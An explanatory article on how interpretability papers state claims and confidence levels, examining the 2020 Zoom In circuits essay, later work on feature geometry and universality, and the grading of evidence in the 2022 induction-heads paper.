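# Explicit claim lists and stated confidence levels in interpretability papers

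## What claim lists and stated confidence levels are

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network computes internally. Some interpretability papers list their main claims explicitly and state how sure the authors are of each one or how strong they think the evidence for it is. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) numbered three claims about image-recognition networks and called all three speculative. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) included a table of grades, such as "Strong, Causal" and "Medium, Correlational", for different versions of their main claim. Other authors less formally open a text with its epistemic status, a short note on how sure they are and how much work they put into it, or attach a probability to a prediction.

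Most papers do none of this. The abstract of *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?* is typical. An induction head is a component of a language model that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever followed it then. If a text has already mentioned Marie Curie, the head makes "Curie" a likelier continuation the next time "Marie" comes up. According to the abstract, this component "may be critical" to a model's ability to learn from its prompt, such heads appear during training at about the same time as a sudden change in the model's error, and there is "robust evidence for IHs". A newcomer cannot tell whether this is evidence that the heads exist, that they copy in the way described, or that they are critical, which are very different things to prove. This isn't careless, since abstracts often compress earlier work this way. But Lipton and Steinhardt (2018),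 in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, objected to the general habit and listed "failure to distinguish between explanation and speculation" among four patterns they wanted the field to drop.

### What interpretability researchers study

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic steps. Training sets its weights, the numbers that govern those steps. When the network processes an input, each layer produces more numbers, called activations. Engineers choose the training procedure but nobody writes the weights by hand, so nobody knows beforehand what method the network will use. One way to study a trained network is to treat it as a black box and compare its inputs with its outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts this with mechanistic interpretability, which examines the weights and activations to work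 out how the network arrives at its output.

The basic unit of interpretability work is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in an image or the presence of French in a text. Researchers often treat a feature as a direction in activation space. If a layer has 1,000 neurons, its activations are a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, and the feature is more strongly present the farther that point lies along the feature's direction. Single neurons would be simpler to study, but many respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also train sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set.

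A circuit is a set of features or components, with the connections between them, that carries out a computation. Universality is the separate question of whether similar features and circuits form in different networks. If they do not, each finding applies to only one network.

Most current language models are transformers. They handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and their attention heads move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. An induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer that copies into each position a record of the token just before it. The induction head then searches for a position whose record matches the current token. To find out whether a component matters, researchers ablate it and see how the model's behaviour changes. Ablating a component means removing or neutralising it, for instance by replacing its output with zero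 or with its average over many inputs.

### Correlation and intervention

Suppose a team wants to know how a chatbot comes to refuse harmful requests. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, work through this case. The cheap study records the activations *h* at some layer over many prompts, notes whether the model refused (*y* = 1) or complied (*y* = 0), and finds that *h* helps to predict *y*:

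$$p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$$

That evidence is correlational. It shows that this layer's activations predict refusal, but not that the layer helps produce it, because an earlier part of the network might influence the activations and the refusal separately.

An intervention deals with that doubt. The team overwrites the activations with a value $\tilde{h}$ of its own choosing, leaves the rest of the computation alone, and compares

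$$p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h})) \quad \text{with} \quad p(y),$$

where "do" marks a value that the experimenter sets instead of merely observing. Ablation is an intervention of this type. If the refusal rate moves, then changing this layer changes refusal, at least on the prompts the team tried. Joshi and colleagues caution against concluding more. The team has not shown that it found *the* refusal mechanism, since other parts of the network may do the same job, and it has no guarantee that the effect will hold against attacks it never tried.

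A solid causal result can still leave unexplained how the model produces the behaviour. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore follows the questions of correlation and causation with a further one, which is what precise algorithm connects the input to the behaviour. Answering it usually requires both interventions and a close manual reading of weights and attention patterns. Authors who grade evidence as "mechanistic" mean roughly that it identifies this algorithm.

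### Confidence level, evidence grade and hedge

A confidence level is the authors' statement, in words or numbers, of how likely they think a claim is to be true. An evidence grade is a label for the strength or kind of support, such as "strong, causal", and is not a probability. A hedge is a word that weakens a claim, such as "may" or "suggests". People easily confuse the three, partly because they tend to rise and fall together, though they don't have to.

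Suppose a paper claims that head 7, one of 50 attention heads in a language model, is mainly responsible for repeating a person's name from earlier in the text. Assume that exactly one head does this job and that, before any experiment, each head is equally likely to be the one. An ablation test always flags the right head, but it also flags each wrong head 5% of the time, because removing a head can disrupt the model in other ways. If the test flags head 7, "strong, causal" is a reasonable grade for the evidence, since the result comes from an intervention and is 20 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The claim is still probably false, with only about a 29% chance of being true. Testing all 50 heads would flag the right one and, on average, 0.05 × 49 = 2.45 wrong ones, so a flagged head has a 1 in 3.45 chance of being the right one.

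Another team might test the same claim after seeing head 7 do this job in nine out of ten closely related versions of the model. In the new version, the team has run no ablation and has only observed that head 7 attends to the earlier name when the model repeats it. This pattern is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The new experiment deserves a grade like "weak, correlational", but it raises the odds that the claim is true from 9:1 to 18:1, so the team should be about 95% confident.

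Either team could write that head 7 "may" drive name repetition, and readers couldn't tell from that word whether the team's confidence was 29% or 95%. The grade describes an experiment, while the confidence level also depends on how plausible the claim was beforehand and how many candidates there were. If a paper gives only the grade, readers have to estimate those other factors themselves.

Organisations that advise governments have rules for separating confidence from likelihood. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) tells authors at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then use both ratings to judge "confidence" on a five-step scale. Probabilities have a separate scale, called "likelihood". *Analytic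 Standards* (2015), from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), similarly requires intelligence analysts to separate the likelihood of an event from their confidence in the basis for the judgement, and forbids them to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The US National Intelligence University (NIU) reports that senior readers' questions showed confusion when assessments mixed the two.

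Climate scientists and intelligence analysts use "confidence" to describe the quality of the support for a claim, and Mastrandrea and colleagues say outright that nobody should read it as a probability. A confidence level in an interpretability paper corresponds to what both fields call likelihood. The two fields also define probability words differently. "Likely" means 66–100% on the climate scale and 55–80% on the intelligence scale.

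Science in general has no such rules. Luke Muehlhauser (2017) wrote guidance on "reasoning transparency" for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. He asks authors to indicate how confident they are in each major claim and what support they have for it. The support can be anything from a careful reading of several studies to a vague impression, as long as the author says which it is. Muehlhauser observes that many scientific papers give little idea of how confident their authors are.

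### What a claim needs before anyone can test it

A stated confidence level is of little use if nobody can find out whether the claim was true. Muehlhauser shows how to make a vague claim checkable with an example from a report on insomnia treatments. The main text described a list of about 70 systematic reviews as fairly complete. In a footnote, Muehlhauser was 70% confident that the list missed fewer than five reviews that were published online before October 2015 and covered at least five randomised trials. Readers can check this by searching for missing reviews.

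A claim about the inside of a network needs five parts before it reaches the same standard. The table applies them to head 7.

| Part | Too vague to test | Testable |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Attention heads | Head 7 of one named model |
| Property asserted | Play a role in repeating names | Accounts for more than half of the model's ability to repeat names |
| Range of models and inputs | Language models | This model only, on English prompts of up to 500 tokens that contain two names |
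| Measurement | Performance suffers without them | The share of correct answers lost when researchers replace the head's output with its average |
| Result that would count against it | None given | A loss of half or less, or a loss no greater than that from ablating a random head |

The property and the measurement have to fit each other, and a small change in wording can decide the outcome. Barez and colleagues define a necessity score, the fraction of performance that disappears when researchers ablate a set of components *S*, and a sufficiency score, the fraction that remains when they neutralise everything else:

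$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M_{\text{without } S}}{M_{\text{intact}}}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M_{\text{only } S}}{M_{\text{intact}}}$$

Suppose that, on the same prompts, a model names the right person 90% of the time when intact, 30% without head 7, and 9% with head 7 alone. Necessity is then 0.67 and sufficiency 0.1. These results support the claim that name repetition depends on head 7 but count against the claim that head 7 produces it unaided. An author who had written only that head 7 "implements" name repetition could say afterward that they meant whichever claim the results supported.

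Familiar terms can also be measured in more than one way. In-context learning, a model's improvement from material in its prompt, has two common measures. Some researchers count correct answers on a task after showing the model a few examples, while others track how far the model's prediction error falls as a text goes on. Olsson and colleagues say they mean the falling error. Without that statement, a critic who used the first measure could not know whether a contrary result counted against their claim.

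A claim's scope determines how much a counterexample matters. Neel Nanda (2025), in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, recommends building a paper around one to three specific claims, which can take several forms, including existence proofs ("at least one example where X happens"), systematic claims ("X is common"), hedged claims and guarantees. Most of these forms change what the author asserts, though Nanda presents them as ways to adjust a claim's confidence. A single exception refutes a guarantee, but an existence proof remains true however many other cases fail. Only the hedged form leaves the assertion unchanged and lowers the author's commitment to it.

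It helps to state early what result would count against a claim. The evaluation protocol that Barez and colleagues recommend starts by specifying the model, the layers, the behaviour and the criteria for success, before anyone applies an interpretability method. They concede that thresholds may lack a theoretical basis, and the "more than half" in the table is certainly arbitrary. Still, even an arbitrary threshold constrains researchers if they set it before the experiment, which a threshold chosen afterwards can't do, however well they argue for it.

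### Two readings of the practice

On one reading, numbered claims and stated confidence levels make a paper easier to refute. Critics can dispute a specific sentence, authors cannot easily deny having meant it, and others can later judge them by the probabilities they stated.

The other reading is that authors use these devices to appear modest without giving anything up. A bold claim labeled "speculative" still attracts attention, and if it turns out to be wrong, the authors can point to the label.

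People who use such labels give some support to both. In *Epistemic statuses are lazy, and that is a good thing*, Devon Zuegel admits to adopting them as a "hack" for publishing half-baked ideas, but still considers them honest and useful. *Belief*, a page on Issa Rice's personal site, explains that such a notice often asks readers not to take a page very seriously or assume that its author believes it. Modesty also brings a reward. Nanda tells authors that integrity about limitations "gains respect from the researchers who matter", and a reader can grant that respect long before anyone has tested the claims. ODNI's standards tell intelligence analysts not to avoid difficult judgements merely to reduce the risk of being wrong, which suggests that ODNI saw a related temptation among them.

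What happens after publication is better evidence of what claim lists and stated confidence levels do than the authors' motives are. If these devices expose claims to refutation, other researchers should take up individual claims as stated, claims with weaker grades or lower confidence should fail more often, and authors should mark which ones failed. If the devices mainly signal modesty, the claims will tend to be ones that no result could count against, later papers will repeat the headline without its grade, and authors will respond to contrary findings by redefining a term or pointing to the original caveat. The most direct check would be calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often claims turn out true, but it requires numerical confidence levels. About eight of ten claims at 80% should hold, but calibration can't be judged from a single paper with three claims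 and no probabilities.

Researchers test well-known claims whether or not a paper numbers them, so extensive follow-up work on a paper with a claim list is weak evidence by itself that the list was useful. Follow-up work supports that conclusion only where the list's wording, confidence levels or failure conditions shaped what later researchers tested.

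## The three numbered claims of the 2020 circuits essay, and what became of them

*Zoom In* appeared in March 2020 in the online journal Distill. Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, had spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons in image-recognition networks, mainly one called InceptionV1, and they wanted other researchers to take up the same close work. Slightly shortened, their claims were these:

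1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and researchers can study and understand them rigorously.
2. Weights connect features to form circuits, which researchers can also study and understand rigorously.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks.

In the simplest case, a direction is just a single neuron.

Olah and colleagues borrowed the three-claim format from biology. In 1839 Theodor Schwann proposed that the cell is the unit of structure and organisation in living things, that each cell is both a distinct entity and a building block, and that new cells form freely, much as crystals do. The first two survive in modern cell theory, but the third was, in their words, "horribly wrong". They concluded that it is worth stating a strong version of one's beliefs, even at the risk of being wrong.

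Biologists could refute Schwann's third claim, that new cells form like crystals, because it described a process they could watch. They eventually saw that cells come from the division of other cells. A strong claim is useful in this way only if it rules something out. The claim that "features are the fundamental unit of neural networks" is bold, but it is hard to name an observation that would refute it.

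Olah and colleagues also said they meant the claims both as empirical statements about networks and as normative ones about how it is useful to understand them. This makes the claims harder to refute. A representation that no single direction captures would be evidence against the empirical claim, but looking for directions might still be the most productive way to study networks. An author who holds both views could therefore give up the empirical claim and keep the same wording as a normative one.

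### One label for unequal evidence

All three claims appear under a heading that labels them speculative, but the support for them varied greatly. For features, thousands of hours of study had convinced Olah and colleagues that the typical neuron is understandable, or if not, that some other direction is. They also reported exceptions, such as a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. For circuits, they gave three worked examples of circuits that detect curves, dog heads and cars.

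For universality, the essay said that "the only evidence we can offer today is anecdotal". Curve detectors and a few other low-level features had been seen in several well-known image networks, including some trained on photographs of places instead of the usual ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. The essay explained that this wasn't enough, because a strong correlation between neurons in two networks doesn't show that they detect the same thing. A detector for fur and a detector for dog bodies, for example, will often fire on the same pictures. Proper evidence would require researchers to characterise several features carefully, find them in many models, and show that the same pattern of weights connects them. The essay still presented universality as "likely true", though only as a suspicion.

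Olah and colleagues called all three claims speculative, but they also ranked them by how much depends on each. They said that circuits research could continue if universality were false, and did not say this of the other two claims. In the best case for universality, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features. In the worst case, they would have to study a handful of important models one at a time and hope that those models stopped changing every year.

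### The seven arguments for curve detectors

The essay's best-supported claim, which is not one of the three numbered ones, is that a family of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 detects curves. Each neuron seems to detect curves of a particular orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments for this claim.

Four of the arguments are about what makes the neurons fire. When the team optimized an image to excite one of them as much as possible, the result was reliably a curve. They regard this as causal evidence, since the procedure adds only what makes the neuron fire more. The ImageNet photographs that excite the neurons most also contain curves in the expected orientation, while those that excite them moderately tend to have imperfect or slightly misaligned curves. The team then drew artificial curves with varying orientations, curvatures and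 backgrounds. The neurons fired only near their own orientation and did not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. When the team rotated a photograph, one detector gradually stopped firing as the detector for the next orientation started, and together the detectors covered every orientation.

The other three arguments come from the weights. First, the connections into a curve detector form a plausible method for detecting curves. At each point along its preferred curve, earlier detectors with a similar orientation excite it and those with the opposite orientation inhibit it. Second, its outgoing connections lead to features that should depend on curves, such as detectors for circles and spirals. Third, the team set all the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, using only their understanding of the method, and the handmade neurons behaved much like the originals.

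These arguments are stronger together. An optimised image shows one thing that excites a neuron, and photographs help show whether other things do too. Photographs contain many properties that go along with curves, and artificial drawings remove most of them. The weights can reveal causes of firing that nobody thought to put in an image. The team saw no sign in them of a cause other than curves, although they didn't understand the role of many small weights.

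The conclusion about the curve neurons is that curves cause them to fire, that each responds to curves at a different orientation, and that any other images that make them fire are rare or have a weaker effect. It explicitly allows for a rare secondary cause. This claim is far more modest than the three numbered ones and far easier to refute, because a common kind of image that had no curves but strongly excited the neurons would contradict it.

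### Where the essay is falsifiable

Olah and colleagues thought that interpretability researchers should make falsifiable claims, as natural scientists do. Statements about a whole network's behaviour are hard to get right, so they proposed making statements about small pieces. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what changing its weights will do.

The arithmetic makes this quite concrete. A neuron in InceptionV1 takes a weighted sum of the activations in the previous layer and outputs zero if the sum is negative:

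$$a = \max\left(0,\ \sum_i w_i x_i + b\right)$$

If a researcher changes one weight from $w_k$ to $w_k'$, the sum changes by $(w_k' - w_k)\,x_k$. A researcher can calculate this number without understanding the network, but needs that understanding to predict how the change will affect the network's response to a picture of a dog. In the dog-head circuit, one pathway handles heads that face left and a mirrored pathway handles heads that face right, and each inhibits the other before later neurons combine them. If this account is right, removing the inhibitory weights should make left-facing heads excite the right-facing pathway more. If it didn't, the account would be wrong. Olah and colleagues left the weight-editing test of this circuit to a future article.

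Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, welcomed the essay in 2020 for offering specific, concrete and testable claims that could form the basis of a field. That fairly describes the claims about particular circuits. It fits the three numbered claims much less well, as checking them for the five parts of a testable claim shows.

| Part | Claim 1: features | Claim 2: circuits | Claim 3: universality | The unnumbered conclusion about curve detectors |
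|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Features in general | Circuits in general | Features and circuits in different networks | One family of neurons in one layer |
| Property asserted | Fundamental, correspond to directions, open to rigorous study | Open to rigorous study | Analogous | Fire for curves, each at its own orientation |
| Range | Neural networks | Neural networks | Models and tasks, with no limit given | InceptionV1, on photographs and drawn images |
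| Measurement | None | None in the claim, weight editing elsewhere in the essay | None | Firing, plus a reading of the weights |
| Result that would count against it | None | None in the claim, a failed weight-editing prediction elsewhere | None | Strong firing for a common kind of image without curves |

Claim 1 makes three separate assertions, and some could be true while others are false: features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, they correspond to directions, and they can be rigorously studied and understood. Researchers have managed to test only the second. The third is about what researchers are able to do, so a failure to understand some feature shows only that nobody has understood it yet. The first half of Claim 2, that features are connected by weights to form circuits, is little more than the definition of a circuit. Claim 3 says that analogous features and circuits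 form across models and tasks, but "analogous" could mean anything from a loose resemblance to nearly identical weights.

### Do features correspond to directions?

In their glossary, Olah and colleagues define a feature as a scalar function of the input, so it has one value for each input, such as how strongly a curve is present. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need more than one number. Days of the week are a natural candidate because a straight line from Monday to Sunday puts those neighbouring days at opposite ends, while a circle keeps every day next to the days before and after it.

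The difficulty is that any pair of ordinary features will also fill a plane, so finding a two-dimensional pattern proves very little. Engels and colleagues therefore had to define what would make a feature truly multi-dimensional. They call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it splits into two parts $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ that meet one of two conditions. The parts may be statistically independent,

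$$p(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = p(\mathbf{a})\,p(\mathbf{b}),$$

as the latitude and longitude of places might be. Or the feature may be a mixture of cases that never occur together, as with a representation of dog breeds in which each breed has its own direction. A feature that no rotation and shift can split in either way is irreducible. Real data never satisfy such conditions exactly, so the team replaced them with two scores that measure how close a feature comes to each.

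They then grouped related features from sparse autoencoders and found circles for days and months in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Three circles they had picked out by eye in GPT-2, for days, months and years, ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 groups on a combined score. To test whether models use the circles, they gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", moved the model's internal position on the circle to that of another day, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activation.

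This is good evidence against the view that all features are single directions, but it isn't quite a test of Claim 1. Engels and colleagues cite *Zoom In* for the general aim of finding features and circuits, but they took their target, the "linear representation hypothesis", from later papers and wrote the definition of irreducibility themselves. They also say their circles are still linear in one sense, because each lies in a low-dimensional flat subspace. An earlier version of their paper had prompted a discussion of this point, which led researchers to separate the claim that every representation lies along a one-dimensional line from the claim that a model's state is a sparse sum of representations. The circles contradict only the first claim. Separating the claims made them clearer, rather than just protecting the hypothesis from a contrary result.

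Engels and colleagues were cautious about how far their result went. They found few other interpretable features of this kind and didn't know whether such features are rare or their method missed them. Their scores are also graded rather than yes-or-no.

Researchers at Anthropic, the AI company where Olah now works, later found a more elaborate case. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues 2026, first published in October 2025) studies how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in text of fixed width. The model receives only a sequence of tokens, so it has to track how many characters the current line already contains. A single direction, the kind of feature Claim 1 describes, explains 98.5% of the variance in this count. But when the team averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve in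 a six-dimensional subspace. This curve is a simple example of a manifold, a smooth shape on which nearby points represent similar values.

The team checked that the model uses this subspace. Removing it seriously hurt the model's predictions only when the correct next token was a line break. In a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long, replacing the activation with the average for a different character count could also change whether the model broke the line.

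The 98.5% figure is a reason for caution, because it is easy to confirm that a feature is a direction. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) had given a similar warning, using dog heads as an example. In the layer just before an image network's dog-head detector, there are detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, and a weighted combination of these predicts dog heads very accurately. A researcher who looks for a dog-head direction in that layer will find one, whether or not the network represents dog heads there.

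However, Gurnee and colleagues could also describe the character count with ten ordinary features, each active over a certain range, such as 35 to 55 characters. Usually two are active at once, and their relative strengths locate a point on the curve. Gurnee and colleagues call the two descriptions dual and compare the ten features with curve detectors, which cover a continuous range of orientations in the same way. Curve detectors were the essay's favourite example, so it had something of this structure from the start. Because enough directions can approximate any curve, the bare statement "features correspond to directions" is nearly impossible to refute. The curved description is simpler, and Gurnee and colleagues say the many separate features impose a "complexity tax", but its simplicity does not show that it is the true one.

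The weekday circle has since turned out to be less smooth than it looked. Engels and colleagues had noticed that "very early on Monday" moves Mistral's representation of Monday a little towards Sunday, which suggested that positions between two days stand for times between them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in three language models. They moved an early activation around the ring at constant speed and found that the later activations changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly between days. To measure this more directly, they calculated how much each late activation $y_i$ responds to a tiny change in each early activation $x_j$ and combined the results in one number:

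$$\lVert J \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\left(\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j}\right)^2}$$

This sensitivity had seven low points, one at each day, which continued inwards and outwards like the spokes of a wheel.

They also looked for what the space between the days might represent. With prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push in a direction off the ring changed it by one to two hours. "Very rainy" moved the representation about as far around the ring as expressions of time did. When prompts expressed uncertainty between two days, the activations moved inwards along a spoke instead of around the ring.

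The result brings the weekdays back towards the picture in the 2020 essay, since a spoke is a direction from the centre of the ring, with something like strength varying along it. The seven spokes still share one plane, so they are not seven independent features, and Engels and colleagues had said that their definition didn't require continuity. Their main result therefore stands. Gupta and colleagues caution that the cause of the low-sensitivity regions isn't settled, and that weekdays are discrete to begin with, so colours or character counts might behave differently. They tested the "continuous manifold assumption", which is again a sharper statement of their own rather than the sentence from 2020.

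### One behaviour, several possible circuits

Knowing a model's features is not enough to tell which circuit uses them. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B arranges the months in a circle, but works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February. It does not move six steps around the circle, as the arrangement might suggest.

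Both methods give the same answer, so checking the model's answers can't show which one it uses. To find out, the team took the part of the activation that carries the result for "six months after August" and inserted it into an ordinary addition problem. If the model had already moved around a circle of twelve months, the inserted activation should not distinguish 14 from 2. In over 60% of these trials, the model gave the ordinary sum, sometimes with 100 added (114 instead of 14). It never answered with a month. The team traced the addition to 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons of the same type. The model also uses these neurons for weekdays, hours and plain numbers.

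This qualifies the conclusion of Engels and colleagues that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. The interventions by Engels and colleagues changed which day or month the model took as its starting point, and Feucht and colleagues also find a circle at that stage. But at the position where the model combines the two inputs, Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle until several layers after the model had combined them.

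The study is also probably the best example here of what the 2020 essay promised about circuits, although the researchers changed activations instead of weights. Two accounts of a circuit led to different predictions, and an experiment supported one of them. But the researchers had to write both accounts themselves, and Claim 2 is equally compatible with either.

A harder problem arises when intervention doesn't single out one circuit. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) cites Méloux and colleagues (2025), who argue that explanations of this kind may be fundamentally non-identifiable, meaning that several distinct circuits match the same behaviour equally well. For example, a network that has to detect "exactly one of A and B" can compute either "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A", which agree on every input. If a network contained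 both circuits, a researcher could keep either one, delete everything else, and find the behaviour intact.

One might hope that a stricter definition of a circuit would remove the ambiguity. Lan and colleagues describe a common requirement called minimality. Let $F_D(M, C)$ measure the mismatch between a circuit $C$ and the full model $M$ on a dataset $D$. Then removing any component $k$ from the circuit should make the mismatch worse:

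$$F_D(M, C \setminus \{k\}) > F_D(M, C) \quad \text{for every } k \in C$$

Both circuits in the logical example pass, since neither contains a useless part. Each is sufficient but not necessary, so a minimal explanation may not be the only one. The choice of measurement can cause further disagreement, because scoring by probabilities instead of the raw scores behind them can change which components look most important.

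None of this refutes Claim 2, which doesn't require each behaviour to have only one circuit. Weight editing can test whether a circuit is present and can produce a behaviour, but, as with the chatbot's refusals, success with one circuit doesn't rule out another part of the network doing the same job. The 2020 essay contains no general method for ruling that out. The closest attempt was the work on curve detectors, which involved reading the weights and looking for a second cause.

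### Universality in small networks

If researchers can't agree on which circuit one network uses, comparing circuits across networks is even harder. The clearest example comes from small networks trained on group operations, even though these tasks have exact mathematical descriptions and might be expected to be among the easiest to agree on. A group operation combines two things of the same kind into a third of that kind. For example, shuffling a pack of cards one way and then another amounts to a single shuffle.

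Chughtai and colleagues in 2023 and Stander and colleagues in 2024 nevertheless published contradictory accounts of the mechanism, as Lan and colleagues recount. Both papers had passed peer review. Wu and colleagues then put the two accounts into a common framework and found that each was partly correct, but that differences in experimental method had prevented a direct comparison. Lan and colleagues use the episode to argue for continuous review of published claims. The episode also matters for universality, because two descriptions of the same mechanism looked incompatible until someone chose a suitable level of description, and two different mechanisms could presumably look alike for a similar reason. Claim 3 doesn't specify the level at which networks have to be "analogous". The researchers in the dispute had to define the candidate algorithms themselves, in much more detail than that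 word provides.

Addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2, is one of the simplest group operations. In reviewing earlier work, Engels and colleagues explain that small networks trained only on such sums represent the numbers in circles but can combine them by either of two algorithms, called "clock" and "pizza". Llama-3.1-8B also has circles for months and weekdays, but it uses neither algorithm on the circle of months. Similar features seem to form readily, while the circuits built on them vary. That would support only half of Claim 3, but because the claim covers features and circuits in a single sentence, the finding could be counted as either partial support or a counterexample. Comparing networks is even harder when researchers find features with sparse autoencoders, which can learn different features from the same data.

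By 2023 Olah had softened the universality claim, writing that it would probably be true "to at least some extent". It was already true in one respect, because image networks reliably learn filters for simple striped patterns in their first layer, a finding the 2020 essay had described as widely accepted. The later version is therefore safer but less informative, since readers can learn little from it about whether a circuit found in one model will turn up in the next.

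### A predicted feature in the mouse

The 2020 essay does propose one test of universality. If artificial networks revealed a visual feature that biologists didn't know about, and biologists then found it in animals, Olah and colleagues would regard this as "extremely strong evidence". Curve detectors could not meet this test because, according to *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), a follow-up article in Distill, researchers had already discovered them in the visual cortex of animals. But some neuroscientists had suggested to the team that high-low frequency detectors might be a candidate. These neurons respond to fine detail on one side and coarse, smooth patterns on the other, and they seem to help a network find the edges of objects, especially against a blurred background.

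A study of mice has since found something similar. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, showed 5,100 photographs to awake mice while recording thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process visual input. They trained an artificial network to predict each neuron's response to any image. For each neuron, they used the network to generate the image predicted to excite it most, and 20 others that differed from one another as much as possible but were still predicted to produce at least 85% of that response. When they showed these images to the same mice, the 20 varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the first, somewhat less than predicted but well above the response to comparison images.

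For many neurons, the images fell into two regions, one where the neuron required a fixed pattern and another where it responded to any patch of a particular texture. In the living animals, blanking out the fixed region reduced the response to 74%, and blanking out the texture region reduced it to 33%. In a random sample of 1,200 neurons, about 77% preferred finer detail in the texture region than in the fixed region, and about 5% preferred the reverse. Ding and colleagues say that this "closely parallels" the high-low frequency detectors in artificial networks, and that the arrangement may be common to biological and artificial vision.

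The finding carries some weight because the researchers searched broadly for whatever images excited each neuron, rather than simply building the expected answer into their experiment. The candidate had also appeared in the essay years before the study came out in a journal. At least one person knew both projects well, since Sophia Sanborn, who co-wrote the mouse study, is thanked in the essay for discussions about its links with neuroscience.

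It falls short of the test the essay described, though, because the study was not designed to check the prediction and did not define beforehand how similar the neurons would have to be. The mouse neurons are defined by their tolerance for different patches of a texture, whereas the artificial ones are defined by a contrast in fineness of detail. The strongest results about boundaries also come from the predictive network rather than the mice. For example, when the researchers replaced the objects and backgrounds in bird photographs with stripes, 99.1% of the modelled neurons preferred an image that contained a boundary. Like InceptionV1, the predictive network is a convolutional image network, so part of the resemblance could come from using one artificial network to study the brain and then comparing the result with another. The tests on living mice and the repetitions with other network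 designs make this less likely but do not fully rule it out, because they mainly confirm that the images excite the right neurons.

*Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2025) also became more careful in its wording between preprint and journal publication. The abstract of the April 2025 preprint said that the results suggested that "universal visual representations govern both biological and artificial systems". The journal version's abstract doesn't mention artificial vision, and the comparison in its discussion says only "may be". One shared type of feature is much better evidence for the journal version's wording than for the preprint's.

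The numbered claim is about models and tasks and does not mention brains, so even a perfect match in mice would have tested something outside it. Failing to find the detectors in mice would not have weakened the claim much either. That isn't necessarily a fault in the test. If the chance of finding such neurons were 30% if brains and artificial networks share many features, and 3% otherwise, then finding them would multiply the odds of shared features by ten, while not finding them would multiply the odds by only about 0.7. Such a test is well worth running, but a claim tested only in this way can gain a lot of support and is never at much risk of being refuted.

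## Grading the evidence for each claim: the induction-heads paper of 2022

*Zoom In* gave three claims the same label, "speculative", though their support was very unequal. Two years later, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson and colleagues argued for one main hypothesis, split it into six versions and graded the evidence for each. Chris Olah, by then at Anthropic, was the paper's corresponding author.

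The hypothesis is that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large language models. Copying repeated text word for word could hardly account for that much, so the hypothesis also includes a looser kind of pattern completion. If something like *A* came before something like *B* earlier in the text, the head makes *B* more likely after the next *A*. Such a head could help translate a sentence, for example, by finding the matching place in the original and making a translation of the next word more likely.

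### What the team measured

In earlier work the team had used "induction head" for a loose cluster of behaviours and mechanisms. For this paper they defined it by behaviour alone. They showed a model a random sequence of tokens, repeated it, and counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time and made that token more likely. Random tokens ensure that the head can't succeed just by using patterns in which words usually go together. The team chose this definition because most language models, unlike "attention-only" ones, contain multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), layers that process each position in the text separately, and these make it much harder to read a mechanism from the weights.

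For in-context learning, the team compared the model's loss at two places in a text:

$$\text{in-context learning score} = L_{500} - L_{50}$$

Here $L_i$ is the average loss on the *i*-th token, and the loss on one token is $-\ln p$, where *p* is the probability the model gave the actual next token. If the loss is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, the score is 2.6 − 3.0 = −0.4 nats, the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. This means the model gives the right token about $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$ times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. The team usually quoted the score without its minus sign.

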